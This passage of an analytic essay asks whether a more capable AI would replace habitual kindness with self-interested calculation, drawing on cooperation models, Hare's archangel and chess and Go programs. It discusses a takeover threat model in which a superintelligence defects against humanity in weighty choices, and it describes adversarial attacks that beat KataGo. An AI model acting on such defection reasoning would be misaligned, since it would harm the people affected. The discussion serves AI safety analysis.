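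### What a further step of thinking is worth

The value of computation is the expected gain from thinking further, minus what the thinking costs. Suppose a traveller usually takes a train that needs 30 minutes. A bus would take either 20 minutes or 50, depending on a connection, and the traveller thinks these equally likely. The timetable in the traveller's pocket contains the answer, but finding it means working through several pages. Without doing so, the traveller expects the bus to take 35 minutes and catches the train. After doing so, the traveller takes the 20-minute bus half the time and the 30-minute train otherwise, which averages 25 minutes. In general terms,

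$$\text{VOC}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a U(a\mid\text{after thinking})\Big]-\max_a U(a\mid\text{now})-\text{cost},$$

where $U(a)$ is the expected utility of action $a$. In this case the value is five minutes less however long the timetable takes to read. If the bus took either 35 minutes or 50, reading the timetable would be worth nothing even if it took no time, since the traveller would take the train regardless. Thinking pays only if it might change what the agent does.

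Lieder and Griffiths use this trade-off to define the best method of thinking for a given mind. Leaving out their symbols for the situation and the environment, the definition is

$$h^{*}=\arg\max_{h\in H}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[u(\text{result})\mid h\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\text{cost}\mid h\big]\Big).$$

$H$ is the set of methods the mind can carry out, and $u(\text{result})$ is the utility of the decision or belief a method leads to. The cost is an opportunity cost, meaning the value of the time and attention the method takes away from other decisions. Resource-rational analysis uses the formula to predict how people think. The researcher specifies the problem a person must solve and the mental operations available, works out the best method, and checks it against what people do in experiments.

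Lieder and Griffiths think evolution, development and learning have mostly solved this equation already, so a person facing a decision can usually rely on a simple rule instead of solving it in their head. This is amortized optimization applied to methods of thinking. They also don't expect people to have a separate rule for every situation. That many rules would be too much work for the mind, partly because it would have to pick the right one each time.

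Kindness might be broad partly because a single disposition to treat people well takes less effort to store and use than different rules for neighbours, customers and strangers on the road. By the same reasoning, a mind with more capacity could make finer distinctions about whom to treat well. Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are.

### A worked case: cooperating by habit

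In *Intuition, deliberation, and the evolution of cooperation*, Bear and Rand (2016), both then at Yale, applied this kind of trade-off to helping others. Their agents meet in pairs. Each agent can cooperate, which means paying a cost $c$ to give the other a larger benefit $b$, or defect, which means doing nothing. A share $p$ of encounters are repeated, so the two will go on meeting. The rest are one-off. Mosleh and Rand (2018), in *Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation*, use the same game with $b = 4$ and $c = 1$, which gives an agent these payoffs:

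| What happens | One-off encounter | Repeated encounter (average per round) |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| The agent cooperates, the partner defects | −1 | 0 |
| The agent defects, the partner cooperates | 4 | 0 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |

Cooperating in a repeated encounter means playing tit-for-tat, so a defector gains once before the partner retaliates, and over a long run that gain averages out to zero per round. In a one-off encounter, defecting yields $c = 1$ more than cooperating, whatever the partner does. It gives 4 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if the partner defects.

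An agent can't immediately tell which kind of encounter it is in. It can follow a habit that ignores the difference, or give something up to find out and then choose. The amount it must give up varies between encounters, as when a person is in a hurry one day and has time the next. That amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to some maximum $D$.

The agent cares only about its own payoff, so it cooperates only when doing so tends to increase that payoff.

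Suppose that partners cooperate in repeated encounters. An agent with a habit of cooperating then gains $b - c$ in each repeated encounter and loses $c$ in each one-off encounter, compared with an agent that always defects. The difference is

$$p(b-c)-(1-p)c = pb-c,$$

which is positive when $p > c/b$. With $p = 0.6$ it comes to 1.4 per encounter, so cooperation is a good habit.

Finding out which kind of encounter it is can improve on the habit only when the encounter turns out to be one-off. A share $p$ of the time, the agent learns that it should cooperate, as it was going to do anyway. The other $1-p$ of the time, it defects and saves $c$. The expected gain from deliberating is therefore

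$$p\times 0+(1-p)\times c=c(1-p).$$

The agent deliberates whenever the price is below this amount, which is 0.4 when $c = 1$ and $p = 0.6$. Because prices are spread evenly between 0 and $D$, the agent deliberates in a fraction $0.4/D$ of encounters, or in all of them if $D$ is 0.4 or less.

| Highest price of finding out ($D$) | Encounters in which the agent finds out | Cooperation in one-off encounters | Cooperation in all encounters |
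|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% | 68% |
| 0.4 or below | 100% | 0% | 60% |

The agent's aims, partners and payoffs stay the same from one row to the next, and only the effort of thinking falls. Cooperation in one-off encounters disappears, while repeated encounters remain fully cooperative because cooperating benefits the agent there. Yudkowsky and Soares predict the same pattern for honour. Yale Scientific's *Cooperating to Understand Cooperation* (2017) quotes Bear on people who will never meet again: "I'm better off being selfish if it would cost me a lot".

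Bear and Rand modelled competition among agents that differed in their habits and their willingness to deliberate. Over many generations, agents with higher payoffs were more likely to survive, and evolution favoured only two types. When repeated encounters were rare, the survivors defected by habit and never deliberated. When repeated encounters were common enough, the survivors cooperated by habit but switched to defection when they deliberated and found that it gave a higher payoff.

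Experiments with people fit the second type fairly well. Bear, Kagan and Rand (2017), in *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition*, cite a meta-analysis of 67 economic games in which experimenters pushed participants towards quick or careful decisions. Deliberation reduced cooperation in games where defecting always paid, and made no difference where cooperating could pay. However, Mosleh and Rand report that a multi-lab replication cast doubt on whether time pressure makes people more cooperative. They add that 66% of the participants under time pressure in those experiments missed the deadline, and that a later study without this problem found the effect again. Researchers have since tested whether language models that reason before answering show a similar pattern.

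### What changes if the agent cares

Economists and psychologists who study human altruism found the model's selfish agent hard to accept. In *Models inconsistent with altruism cannot explain the evolution of human cooperation*, Myrseth and Wollbrant object that no altruist could survive in the model. An altruist would cooperate even when it knew an encounter was one-off, so it would lose $c$ where others lost nothing and would leave fewer successors. Yet many people help out of sympathy or because giving feels good, and some pay to punish those who cheat others. Myrseth and Wollbrant conclude that the model can't settle whether human cooperation comes from intuition.

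The objection also helps answer whether a smarter mind would stop being kind, which they don't discuss. Suppose an agent counts each unit of benefit to its partner as worth $w$ units of its own. In a one-off encounter, it gives up $c$ by cooperating and gains $wb$. If $w$ is above $c/b$, which is a quarter with these payoffs, the agent wants to cooperate in both kinds of encounter. Finding out which kind it is in would never change its choice, so doing so has no value, however little computation it takes. An agent with $w = 0.1$ would still defect once it knew the encounter was one-off, because it would gain only 0.4 from its partner's benefit and give up 1.

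Making thinking easier therefore removes only the cooperation that was a means to an end. Evolution in Bear and Rand's model would eliminate an agent that cared this much about its partner. But an AI company selects for different things than natural selection does, and might reward considerate behaviour in one-off encounters as well as repeated ones.

In Bear and Rand's model, evolution never favours agents that defect by habit and cooperate after thinking. *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation in cooperation* shows that this result depends on deliberation costs being evenly spread, and that such agents can evolve when the costs follow other distributions. Stephan Jagau of the University of Amsterdam had presented this generalization the year before, and the abstract in the Tinbergen Institute's *PhD Lunch Seminars Amsterdam* (2016) mentions hump-shaped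 distributions such as the normal curve, in which most costs lie near the middle. Thinking therefore doesn't always make selfish agents less cooperative, because an agent that defects by habit can decide to cooperate when cooperating benefits it.

Deliberation can also change the habit itself. *Assortativity in cognition* (Bilancini, Boncinelli and Vicario, 2023) simulates 500 agents that learn their habits from the rewards that cooperating and defecting have brought them. The more often these agents deliberate, the more cooperative their habits become, because deliberators reliably cooperate in repeated encounters, and their partners learn that cooperation is rewarded. The agents' deliberate choices remain as selfish as before, however, and an agent that always deliberated would never use its friendlier habit.

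The network of contacts matters too. Mosleh and Rand placed 100 agents in networks where each met only its neighbours and tended to copy successful ones. With few neighbours, cooperators end up next to other cooperators, and an agent that switches to defection is soon surrounded by defectors. Agents therefore deliberate less, and when they have fewer than $b/c$ neighbours (here four), evolution favours cooperation whatever the share of repeated encounters. A selfish agent has more reason to keep a cooperative habit if its partners are likely to behave as it does. That might be true among many copies of one AI system, but it is much less plausible between an AI and people.

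### Minds for which thinking is cheap

The table shows the effect of thinking taking fewer resources for one kind of decision. Omohundro applies the claim to whole minds. His slides for a 2011 talk, Self-Aware Systems' *Design Principles for Safe AGI*, describe "rationally shaped" minds. Evolution shapes organisms, economies shape corporations, researchers shape AI systems, and a self-improving AI shapes its successors. In each case, the mind selected is the one that does best with a given amount of time and memory, which is close to Russell and Subramanian's idea of bounded optimality.

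Omohundro argues that as computational resources grow, the best architecture changes in a regular order. A shop that sells on credit can illustrate this order. With almost no computation, the owner follows a stimulus-response rule, such as giving credit to everyone or to nobody. A little more allows simple learning, so the owner becomes stricter after a bad month. With episodic memory, the owner remembers who failed to pay. With deliberation, the owner works out what a particular customer will probably do and what the neighbours will think of a refusal. Next come meta-reasoning, where the owner decides which customers are worth that much thought, then self-improvement, where the owner redesigns the procedure, and finally full rationality.

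On this account, the owner trusts everyone because they lack resources, and computation gradually replaces that trust. Nothing in this process protects the customers unless the owner wants them to do well. This account is the strongest theoretical support for the swap that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

But exact planning takes too much computation for real minds to reach the final stage, so they stay somewhere in the middle. It is also not obvious that more capable minds give up less when they stop to think. Lieder and Griffiths measure what a mind gives up by what it could have done with the same resources. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster than a person might also have a thousand times as many profitable things to think about. Working out whether one customer will ever come back would then mean giving up about as much, relative to everything else, as it does for a person.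 Faster thinking probably does lower $D$ for many decisions, but perhaps by less than the increase in speed suggests.

How well calculation works also depends on other people's computing power. Eli Tyre, who writes about AI risk, has suggested that people with greater mental capacity would lie more and calculate personal advantage more. But such calculation takes effort and others can detect it, so sincerely caring about one's friends competes well with constant scheming. Tyre expects this to be less true of AI systems, which can have much greater mental capacity, but adds that a mind of any size will meet some problems for which simple rules work better.

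Tyre further suggests that a sufficiently capable mind might have a general process for choosing the right level of approximation for each small decision, using a crude rule for some and a long calculation for others. The distinction between calculating properly and using a heuristic would then mean little. Asking whether a superintelligence "runs on heuristics" would not be very informative, because it would use them wherever they suited the decision.

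This seems right about the mixture, but choosing the level also takes computation. Russell and Subramanian found that making this choice perfectly, the metalevel problem, is often harder than the original decision. Lieder and Griffiths accept that even a resource-rational mind might need heuristics for choosing its heuristics. So the chooser Tyre describes would itself be approximate, and at some point a rule would have to settle how long to think. That rule could be "spend more thought where more is at stake", which favours calculation about the choices that worry Yudkowsky and Soares.

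The rules that survive may also be unfamiliar. A forum post, *Biased AI heuistics*, suggests that a very capable AI might use many shortcuts that no human shares. People understand idealized agents, and human biases fairly well, but they might not be able to predict this AI at all. A commenter replied that rules exist because they take less computation, so an outside observer should also find them easier to work out.

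### When a free calculation still loses

The case for rules so far has rested on the time and effort that thinking takes, but Gigerenzer argues that rules can beat calculation even with unlimited computing power. Much of his work concerns simple rules that ignore most of the available information yet predict as well as, or better than, elaborate statistical models.

One of his favourite examples is the rule of dividing money equally among the available investments. The standard alternative, for which Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize, calculates the best mix from past returns. In 2009, Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared equal division with 14 such models on seven sets of data, and none of the models was consistently better. They estimated that with 50 assets, the basic version of the calculation would need about 500 years of data (6,000 months) to reliably beat the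 simple rule. Extra processing power would not make up for the lack of data.

Statisticians explain this with two kinds of error. Bias is the error that remains however much data a method sees, because its assumptions are wrong. Variance is the error that comes from the accidents of the particular sample, which would have led to a different estimate if the sample had been different. For an estimate of a fixed quantity,

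$$\text{average squared error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

A simple rule tends to have high bias and little variance. A flexible model has less bias, but it can overfit, which means treating accidents of the sample as real patterns.

Suppose someone new to a village wants to predict how often a particular neighbour returns favours. Villagers return 60% of favours on average, and individuals typically differ from that by about ten percentage points. The newcomer could follow a simple rule and assume 60% for everyone. This ignores everything about the neighbour, but its average squared error is only $0.1^2 = 0.01$, which means it is typically wrong by about 10 points. The newcomer could instead use the neighbour's own record, which has no bias. After five favours, though, the record's average squared error is about $0.23/5 = 0.046$, a typical error of about 21 points. The record becomes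 more accurate than the rule only after about 23 favours.

Griffiths gives a related example in which thinking, not data, is scarce. Someone deciding whether to play Russian roulette could imagine the outcomes of random plays. With one bullet in six chambers, they would need to imagine 38 plays to be 99.9% sure of imagining at least one death. A person who gives disproportionate attention to extreme outcomes decides correctly much sooner, but overestimates how likely those outcomes are. Griffiths uses this to explain why people think too much about sharks and plane crashes. A much faster mind would have little use for this bias, since it could imagine 38 plays almost instantly. But it could not observe a neighbour's favours before they happened, so the village example applies to both fast and slow minds.

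How far this counts against calculation depends on the calculation. An ideal calculator would combine the village average with the neighbour's record, weighting each by its reliability. After five favours, it would typically be wrong by about 9 points, compared with 10 for the simple rule. To get even this small advantage, it has to know the village average and how much villagers differ, and a machine with the wrong assumptions about villagers could do worse than the rule. *The roots of rationality* makes the general point with the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no method is best in every environment, because any assumption a method makes will lead to errors in some environment. Gigerenzer's argument is therefore strong against minds that trust elaborate estimates made from little data, but it has little force against a mind that knows how uncertain its estimates are, and such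 a mind will often behave much as if it followed the simple rule.

The same thing happens in the cooperation game. Bear and colleagues extended the original model to agents whose deliberation sometimes gives the wrong answer. Suppose 60 of 100 encounters are repeated and 40 are one-off, and deliberation identifies the kind of encounter correctly 75% of the time. It correctly labels 30 encounters as one-off, but also mislabels 15 repeated ones as one-off. An agent that defects in all 45 saves $30 \times 1 = 30$ in the one-off encounters. If its partners cooperate, it loses $15 \times 3 = 45$ in missed cooperation in the repeated ones, so it would have done better never to deliberate, even if deliberating took no effort.

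With these payoffs, deliberation has to be right about 82% of the time to be worth anything. If the partner could give a benefit of 10 instead of 4, the figure rises to about 93%, because an agent then loses more by mistaking a lasting relationship for a brief one. Bear and colleagues accordingly find that agents with fallible judgement deliberate less as $b$ rises, and that evolution can favour agents who ignore fairly good clues about whom they will meet again. An agent that knows it sometimes misjudges people therefore has a selfish reason to keep treating them well even when it calculates that betrayal would benefit it more. But a more capable mind would presumably misjudge them less often, and beyond some level of accuracy this reason disappears.

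### Hare's archangel

Moral philosophers asked a version of this question before computer scientists did much with it. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), the British philosopher R. M. Hare imagined a being he called the archangel, with superhuman powers of thought, superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses. In a new situation, the archangel sees at once what would follow from every available action and chooses the best. It needs no moral rules of thumb, trained sense of guilt or good habits. At the other extreme is Hare's "prole", who can't reason about morality at all and has to rely on intuitions learned from others.

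Hare thought that real people have something of each. Most of the time, they should follow simple principles such as keeping promises and not lying, because in the moment they lack time and information and are tempted to reason in their own favour. When they have time to think more like archangels, they can examine those principles and ask which ones lead to the best results when people like themselves adopt and follow them.

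Hare's archangel makes exactly the swap that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, but nobody needs to fear it, because it follows Hare's utilitarianism and gives equal weight to the preferences of everyone affected. It gives up the habit of kindness but keeps all the concern for others that made the habit worth having. A patient would be safer with an archangel than with a kind doctor who sometimes makes mistakes.

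Hare's account also shows what can go wrong for a mind that mistakenly believes it is an archangel. People who calculate that a lie or a killing would be for the best are often wrong, and often in ways that suit them. Hare's remedy is to keep to the principle even when a calculation seems to favour breaking it. An AI with good aims and imperfect judgement would have the same reason to keep firm rules about how it treats people, and if it reasoned well it would see this. An AI whose aims were indifferent to people would have reason to keep such rules only for its own advantage, and only as long as its errors were likely to harm its interests.

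### Small choices and large ones

In Bear and Rand's model, the gain from deliberating is $c(1-p)$, so it grows with what a one-off defection would save, while the effort of thinking need not grow in the same way. Suppose that thinking takes a lot of effort, with $D = 10$, and that $p$ is still 0.6. When $c = 1$, the agent finds out whether an encounter is one-off only 4% of the time, and it cooperates in 96% of one-off encounters. If the stakes are ten times as high, it finds out 40% of the time. At 25 times, it always finds out and never cooperates in one-off encounters. When the stakes are high enough, thinking is worth the effort even for an agent that finds it hard. Habits survive where choices are frequent and little depends on each, such as whether to hold a door open or answer a stranger's question politely.

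A superintelligence might therefore stay courteous by habit in millions of small exchanges, yet still calculate when it faced a rare and weighty choice, such as what to do with humanity. Even an enormous calculation would use few resources compared with those at stake in that choice. This is an inference from a simple model of selfish agents, and no one has observed it in a machine. But it weakens the hope that limited computation would be enough to protect people, since it would protect them least in the choices that affect them most.

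If humanity is as weak as Yudkowsky and Soares expect and has little to offer a superintelligence, $b$ is small in this model. With $c = 1$ and $p = 0.6$, cooperation stops being worthwhile even as a habit once $b$ falls below about 1.7. If the machine can also tell that people will never be in a position to respond, $p$ is close to zero, and a selfish agent has no reason to keep the habit at any level of intelligence.

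But a choice that comes up only once provides no track record, so the machine would have to rely on an untested model of what would follow from getting rid of people. Gigerenzer expects elaborate calculation to do badly in that situation. High stakes make it worth thinking longer, but the results are less reliable when the choice is rare, and an error here could not be undone. A cautious agent might therefore put off the choice and keep people around while it learned more, though this would protect them only until it was confident.

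A society could also hand over its affairs to machines through many small decisions about land, energy, credit and hiring, each too minor to be worth much thought, rather than in a single moment of choice. What became of people would then depend largely on a machine's habits in minor matters, and especially on whether those habits included consideration for people.

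## Experiments on superhuman game-playing programs

Researchers can use programs that play chess and Go far better than any person to measure how much a strong player relies on habit and how much on calculation. Winning is an exact aim, and the rules specify precisely what each move does. Researchers can also stop a trained program from looking ahead to future positions and see how much worse it plays, which they can't do with a human grandmaster.

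Most of these measurements use Elo ratings, a scale on which the difference between two ratings predicts results. If player A has rating $R_A$ and player B has rating $R_B$, A's expected score per game is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

A rating lead of 200 points predicts a score of about 76%, and a lead of 400 points about 91%. Ratings are relative only to opponents in the same pool, so a player rated 2,900 on one list can be weaker than a player rated 2,500 on another.

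### How AlphaGo Zero learns from its own search

In 2017 Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned Go from the rules alone by playing against itself. It has one neural network, which takes a board position $s$ and returns two things:

$$(p, v) = f_\theta(s).$$

$p$ gives a probability for every possible move, $v$ estimates the current player's chance of winning, and $\theta$ is the network's adjustable settings. Both outputs are amortized answers, because the network produces them in one pass without simulating future moves.

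The program then searches. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows, at every step, the move with the highest value of

$$Q + U, \qquad U \propto \frac{P}{1+N}.$$

$P$ is the probability the network first gave the move, $N$ is the number of simulations that have already tried it, and $Q$ is the average rating of the positions those simulations reached through it. When a simulation reaches a position the program has not yet examined, the network rates it once, and the program includes that rating in the average for every move that led there.

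Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B 0.2, and $U$ is exactly $P/(1+N)$. Neither move has been tried, so A scores 0.6, B scores 0.2, and the first simulation goes to A. The network rates the resulting position at −0.2, on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). A's score falls to $-0.2 + 0.3 = 0.1$, below B's 0.2, so the second simulation goes to B. If the network rates that position at 0.4, B's score rises to $0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5$, and the next simulation explores the moves that follow B. After 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds, the program usually plays the move it has visited most. Here that would probably be B, even though the network initially gave A a higher probability.

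Training feeds the result back into the network. Let $\pi$ be the visit counts turned into probabilities, and let $z$ be the final result of the game, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce

$$(z-v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term shifts the network's rating towards the game's result. The second shifts its guesses towards the moves the search favoured, and the third keeps the settings from growing too large. The next network will therefore suggest B sooner, and the next search will start from a better guess.

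After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days, reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. The same network reached 3,055 when it played its most probable move without any search. That is slightly below the 3,144 of the 2015 program that beat the European champion, so the network's learned heuristics alone play at about the level of a strong professional. If the Elo formula held for a gap as large as 2,130 points, the network without search would win roughly one game in 200,000 against the same network with search.

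Search is also weak without good heuristics. At the start of training, AlphaGo Zero had the same search procedure as the fully trained program, but its network was untrained and it played at random.

This loop suggests how a mind could lose kindness but keep using heuristics. AlphaGo Zero relies on quick judgements throughout, and they improve with training. But calculation shapes those judgements, because training weakens a habit whenever search shows that the habitual move does badly. A more general mind that trained its quick responses on its own plans could keep many habits but lose the kind ones, if its planning repeatedly showed that kindness didn't serve its aims. If its aims included other people's welfare, the same process would make it better at helping them.

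AlphaGo Zero also developed its habits in a different order from people. Go players learn early about ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero understood them only much later in its training, after it had worked out many subtler ideas. This may be because a person reads a ladder by following one forced move after another, while a network has to learn to recognize how it will end.

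### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to train a network to play chess without search. They took positions from 10 million human games and had the chess engine Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, which would take a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years to compute. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the estimates. To play, the network rates every legal move and picks the highest-rated one.

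The network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which the group described as grandmaster level. It can't have done this by memorizing positions, since almost every new game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. Against other programs on Lichess, its rating was only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the two pools of players may not be comparable, and that programs exploit its occasional tactical mistakes more than people do. The network also sometimes failed to make progress in completely won positions, because it rated several moves as equally certain to win and didn't follow a plan from one move to the next. The group worked around this by letting Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions, so the network's games were not entirely free of search.

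They also ran a tournament with versions of two other programs, AlphaZero (DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero) and the open-source Leela Chess Zero, which uses the same method:

| Program | Plays the network's most probable move | Rates each option once and plays the best | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | – | 2,299 | – |
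| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | – | – | 2,935 |

Searching with only 400 simulations per move made AlphaZero and Leela more than 400 points stronger than the better of their two searchless versions.

Networks have since improved a good deal. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained one whose internal design follows the geometry of the chessboard. On a rating scale that sets Ruoss and colleagues' network at 2,299, it reached 2,374 in a single pass and 2,466 when it rated each legal move. The single pass takes about a fifty-sixth of the computation that Ruoss and colleagues' network uses for a move. Comparisons across the two tournaments are rough, but the new network still seems to be nearly 400 points below the older Leela with 400 simulations, and would be expected to score about one point in ten against it.

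Search remained useful with the better network. When Monroe and colleagues put the network into the full Leela program, it added over 100 points to Leela's strength with search, and versions of Leela with such networks beat Stockfish in several computer tournaments. Better guidance about which moves to examine makes each second of calculation more useful.

It is still unclear how strong the searchless networks are in human terms. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" because the ratings behind it come from fast online games and matches between programs. Nobody has tested these networks at the slow time controls of serious human tournaments. The only result they found outside those settings comes from an exhibition reported in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), where a Leela network won all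 five games against a player rated above 2,100. That rating indicates a strong club player, well short of a grandmaster.

Miłosz and colleagues also point out a flaw in how these networks learn. Leela's network learns to copy the visit counts of a search, which show which moves are worth examining. When it plays without search, it needs to pick the best move, which may be a different one. In 71% of the puzzles that the network failed, the right answer was its second choice. The researchers had it play against itself without search and rewarded it for results. After about 2,000 training steps, it solved 94.9% of a large set of puzzles, up from 93.9%, and found 81% of forced mates in four moves, up from 77%. Its playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly.

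A comparison network trained only on puzzles improved most at puzzles but lost about 260 rating points in actual play. Habits reflect the conditions in which a system learned them, so a system trained on a stand-in for the real aim can get better at the stand-in and worse at the aim. A company that trained an AI to do well on tests of considerate behaviour would have to check whether the AI had become less considerate outside the tests.

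A network may also look ahead within its single pass, so switching off the external search may not remove everything that resembles search. But *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes a Leela network in which learned preferences override that look-ahead.

### How much thinking does training replace?

The board game Hex allows a more exact measurement. Two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Researchers can make the game harder by enlarging the board. A program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to nine by nine, which gives them a fixed standard to measure against.

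In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks of different sizes with the AlphaZero method and tested snapshots of them with searches of between 1 and 512 positions per move. For every tenfold increase in training computation, a program could use about fifteen times less computation during play and remain equally strong, until the search was down to a single position.

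Whether the trade is worth making depends on how often the program will play. Suppose training takes $T$ units of computation, each move takes $t$, and the program will make $n$ moves in its lifetime. The total is $T + nt$. With ten times the training it becomes $10T + nt/15$, which is lower when

$$9T < \tfrac{14}{15}\,nt, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad nt > 9.6\,T \text{ (approximately)}.$$

Storing answers in advance saves computation once searching during all of a program's games would take about ten times as much computation as its training. A program that will play a million games should therefore rely heavily on stored answers, while one built for a single match should search during play.

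The result agrees with Bear and Rand's model of when habits survive, and it adds a measured trade-off rate for one small game. Nobody knows whether the figure of fifteen applies to choices about how to treat people. Hex has few rules, and the networks trained on exactly the game they later played. The inequality doesn't account for that advantage, and without it a stored answer may be much less useful.

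Jones had expected computation during play to improve play much more than the same amount of computation during training, and later explains why it might not. A search has to find a good move for only one position, while training has to improve the moves for every position that might come up. Training therefore needs a lot of computation for each gain, but the gain applies in every later game.

### Stockfish

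Yudkowsky and Soares use Stockfish to argue that strong performance doesn't require feelings. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that Stockfish "is neither happy nor sad" and still beats the best humans. They add that a player does better to protect pawns when that seems likely to help win than to grow attached to them.

Stockfish calculates far more than a person does. It looks for the move that leaves the opponent's best reply as weak as possible, then the best answer to that reply, and so on. Its developers say that version 18, released in January 2026, can examine over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware and is stronger than any human even on old machines.

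Even at 500 million positions a second, a program can't search every line very deeply. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so searching every line seven moves deep, counting each side's moves separately, means examining about 22 billion positions, which takes 44 seconds. Searching eight moves deep takes 22 minutes. Alpha-beta pruning skips the remaining replies to a move once one reply refutes it, which at best roughly doubles the depth a program can reach in the same time. Stockfish regularly searches much deeper than that by giving little or no time to moves that its rules of thumb mark as unpromising.

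Even then, the search stops long before the end of most games. In older versions, programmers wrote the rules for judging the positions it reached, with a value for each piece and adjustments for factors such as king safety. Stockfish 16.1, released in 2024, removed these handwritten rules and used only neural networks to judge positions. For version 19, released in 2026, the developers trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions that a strong Leela network had rescored. Leela's networks learn from Leela's own searches, so when Stockfish judges a position, it uses a compressed record of another program's calculations.

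Stockfish does have something like a standing preference for keeping its pawns, since its stored evaluation normally rates a position with an extra pawn more highly. It gives a pawn up when the search finds something better, and it would lose the preference altogether if retraining showed that pawns didn't help to win. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that it has no attachment to pawns in the human sense. Stockfish is good evidence that a player can value something purely as a means and play superbly, but it isn't evidence that strong players do without heuristics.

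This mixture has kept Stockfish at the top. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that one of the main computer rating lists had Stockfish at 3,652 and Leela at 3,444 on 19 April 2026. These ratings are not comparable with those in the table above, because the pool of opponents and the time limits differ. Stockfish beat Leela 57.5 to 42.5 in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship in 2025, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time*. It won the title again in 2026, against an engine called Reckless.

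Stockfish searches more, while Leela relies on a larger network that judges positions better, so their matches also compare two ways of dividing the work between search and judgement. In one position, a network's stored judgement was more accurate than a very large search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a game in which Leela was losing but built a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side can't break. The paper's largest network, in a single pass, gave a 92.8% probability to the only move that held the draw and rated the position as probably drawn. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and rated its own position as easily winning. For more than 100 moves, its evaluation stayed at a level that normally means a better than 99% chance of victory, but the game was drawn.

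Chess fortresses are hard for search because the stronger side can't make progress, so every line ends with that side still ahead in pieces and the evaluation still counting them as an advantage. The Stockfish developers say that version 18 handles fortresses much better, partly because it now corrects its evaluations using patterns it finds during the search. So better heuristics helped reduce a fault in calculation.

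### Superhuman programs that lose to strange play

The clearest failures of learned judgement come from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs available. KataGo uses the same combination of network and search as AlphaGo Zero. The attacker practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict its replies. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

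The attacker is a poor Go player that amateurs beat easily. It wins by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounding the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late, and then loses a large number of stones at once. People can learn the method. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play.

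More search helped less than one might expect. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, far more than it needs to outplay any professional, the attacker still won roughly seven games in ten. This is probably because the network that misjudges the ring also guides the search. If the network rates the ring as safe, the search spends little time on the moves that threaten it, and the positions where the search stops get the same mistaken rating. Calculation can correct a bad heuristic only if it goes far enough to reach the consequences, which is less likely when the same heuristic guides which moves are examined.

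KataGo's developers tried to repair the fault by adding examples of such rings to its training. Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* One repeatedly trained KataGo against new attackers, and the other replaced its network with one of a different design. Some of the defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring.

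These results show that a program can beat every human in ordinary play and still be very far from an idealized optimizer. They are also a warning against relying on an AI's learned kindness. A disposition that works in millions of ordinary cases can fail in a rare one that nobody thought of, especially if someone goes looking for it. KataGo failed this way even though it had a far clearer objective and far more practice than any system learning to treat people well.

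### Human experts

Strong human players rely on the same mixture. In the 1970s William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master replaced about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about 4. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did no better than the beginner, though later researchers found a small advantage even then. Many psychologists concluded that chess expertise consists mainly of recognizing familiar patterns.

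Van Opheusden and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise Increases Planning Depth in Human Gameplay*, tested whether experts plan further ahead. They used a game that takes minutes to learn, in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a board of 36 squares. They fitted a model of limited search to players' choices in the laboratory and in a very large number of games on a phone app. Better players looked more moves ahead and rebuilt positions from memory more accurately, and practice improved both abilities.

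The evidence from games doesn't fit the idea that calculation steadily replaces heuristics as a mind becomes more capable. It only partly fits Omohundro's sequence, in which later stages add deliberation to learning, because in games the earlier stages also keep improving.

### What games leave out

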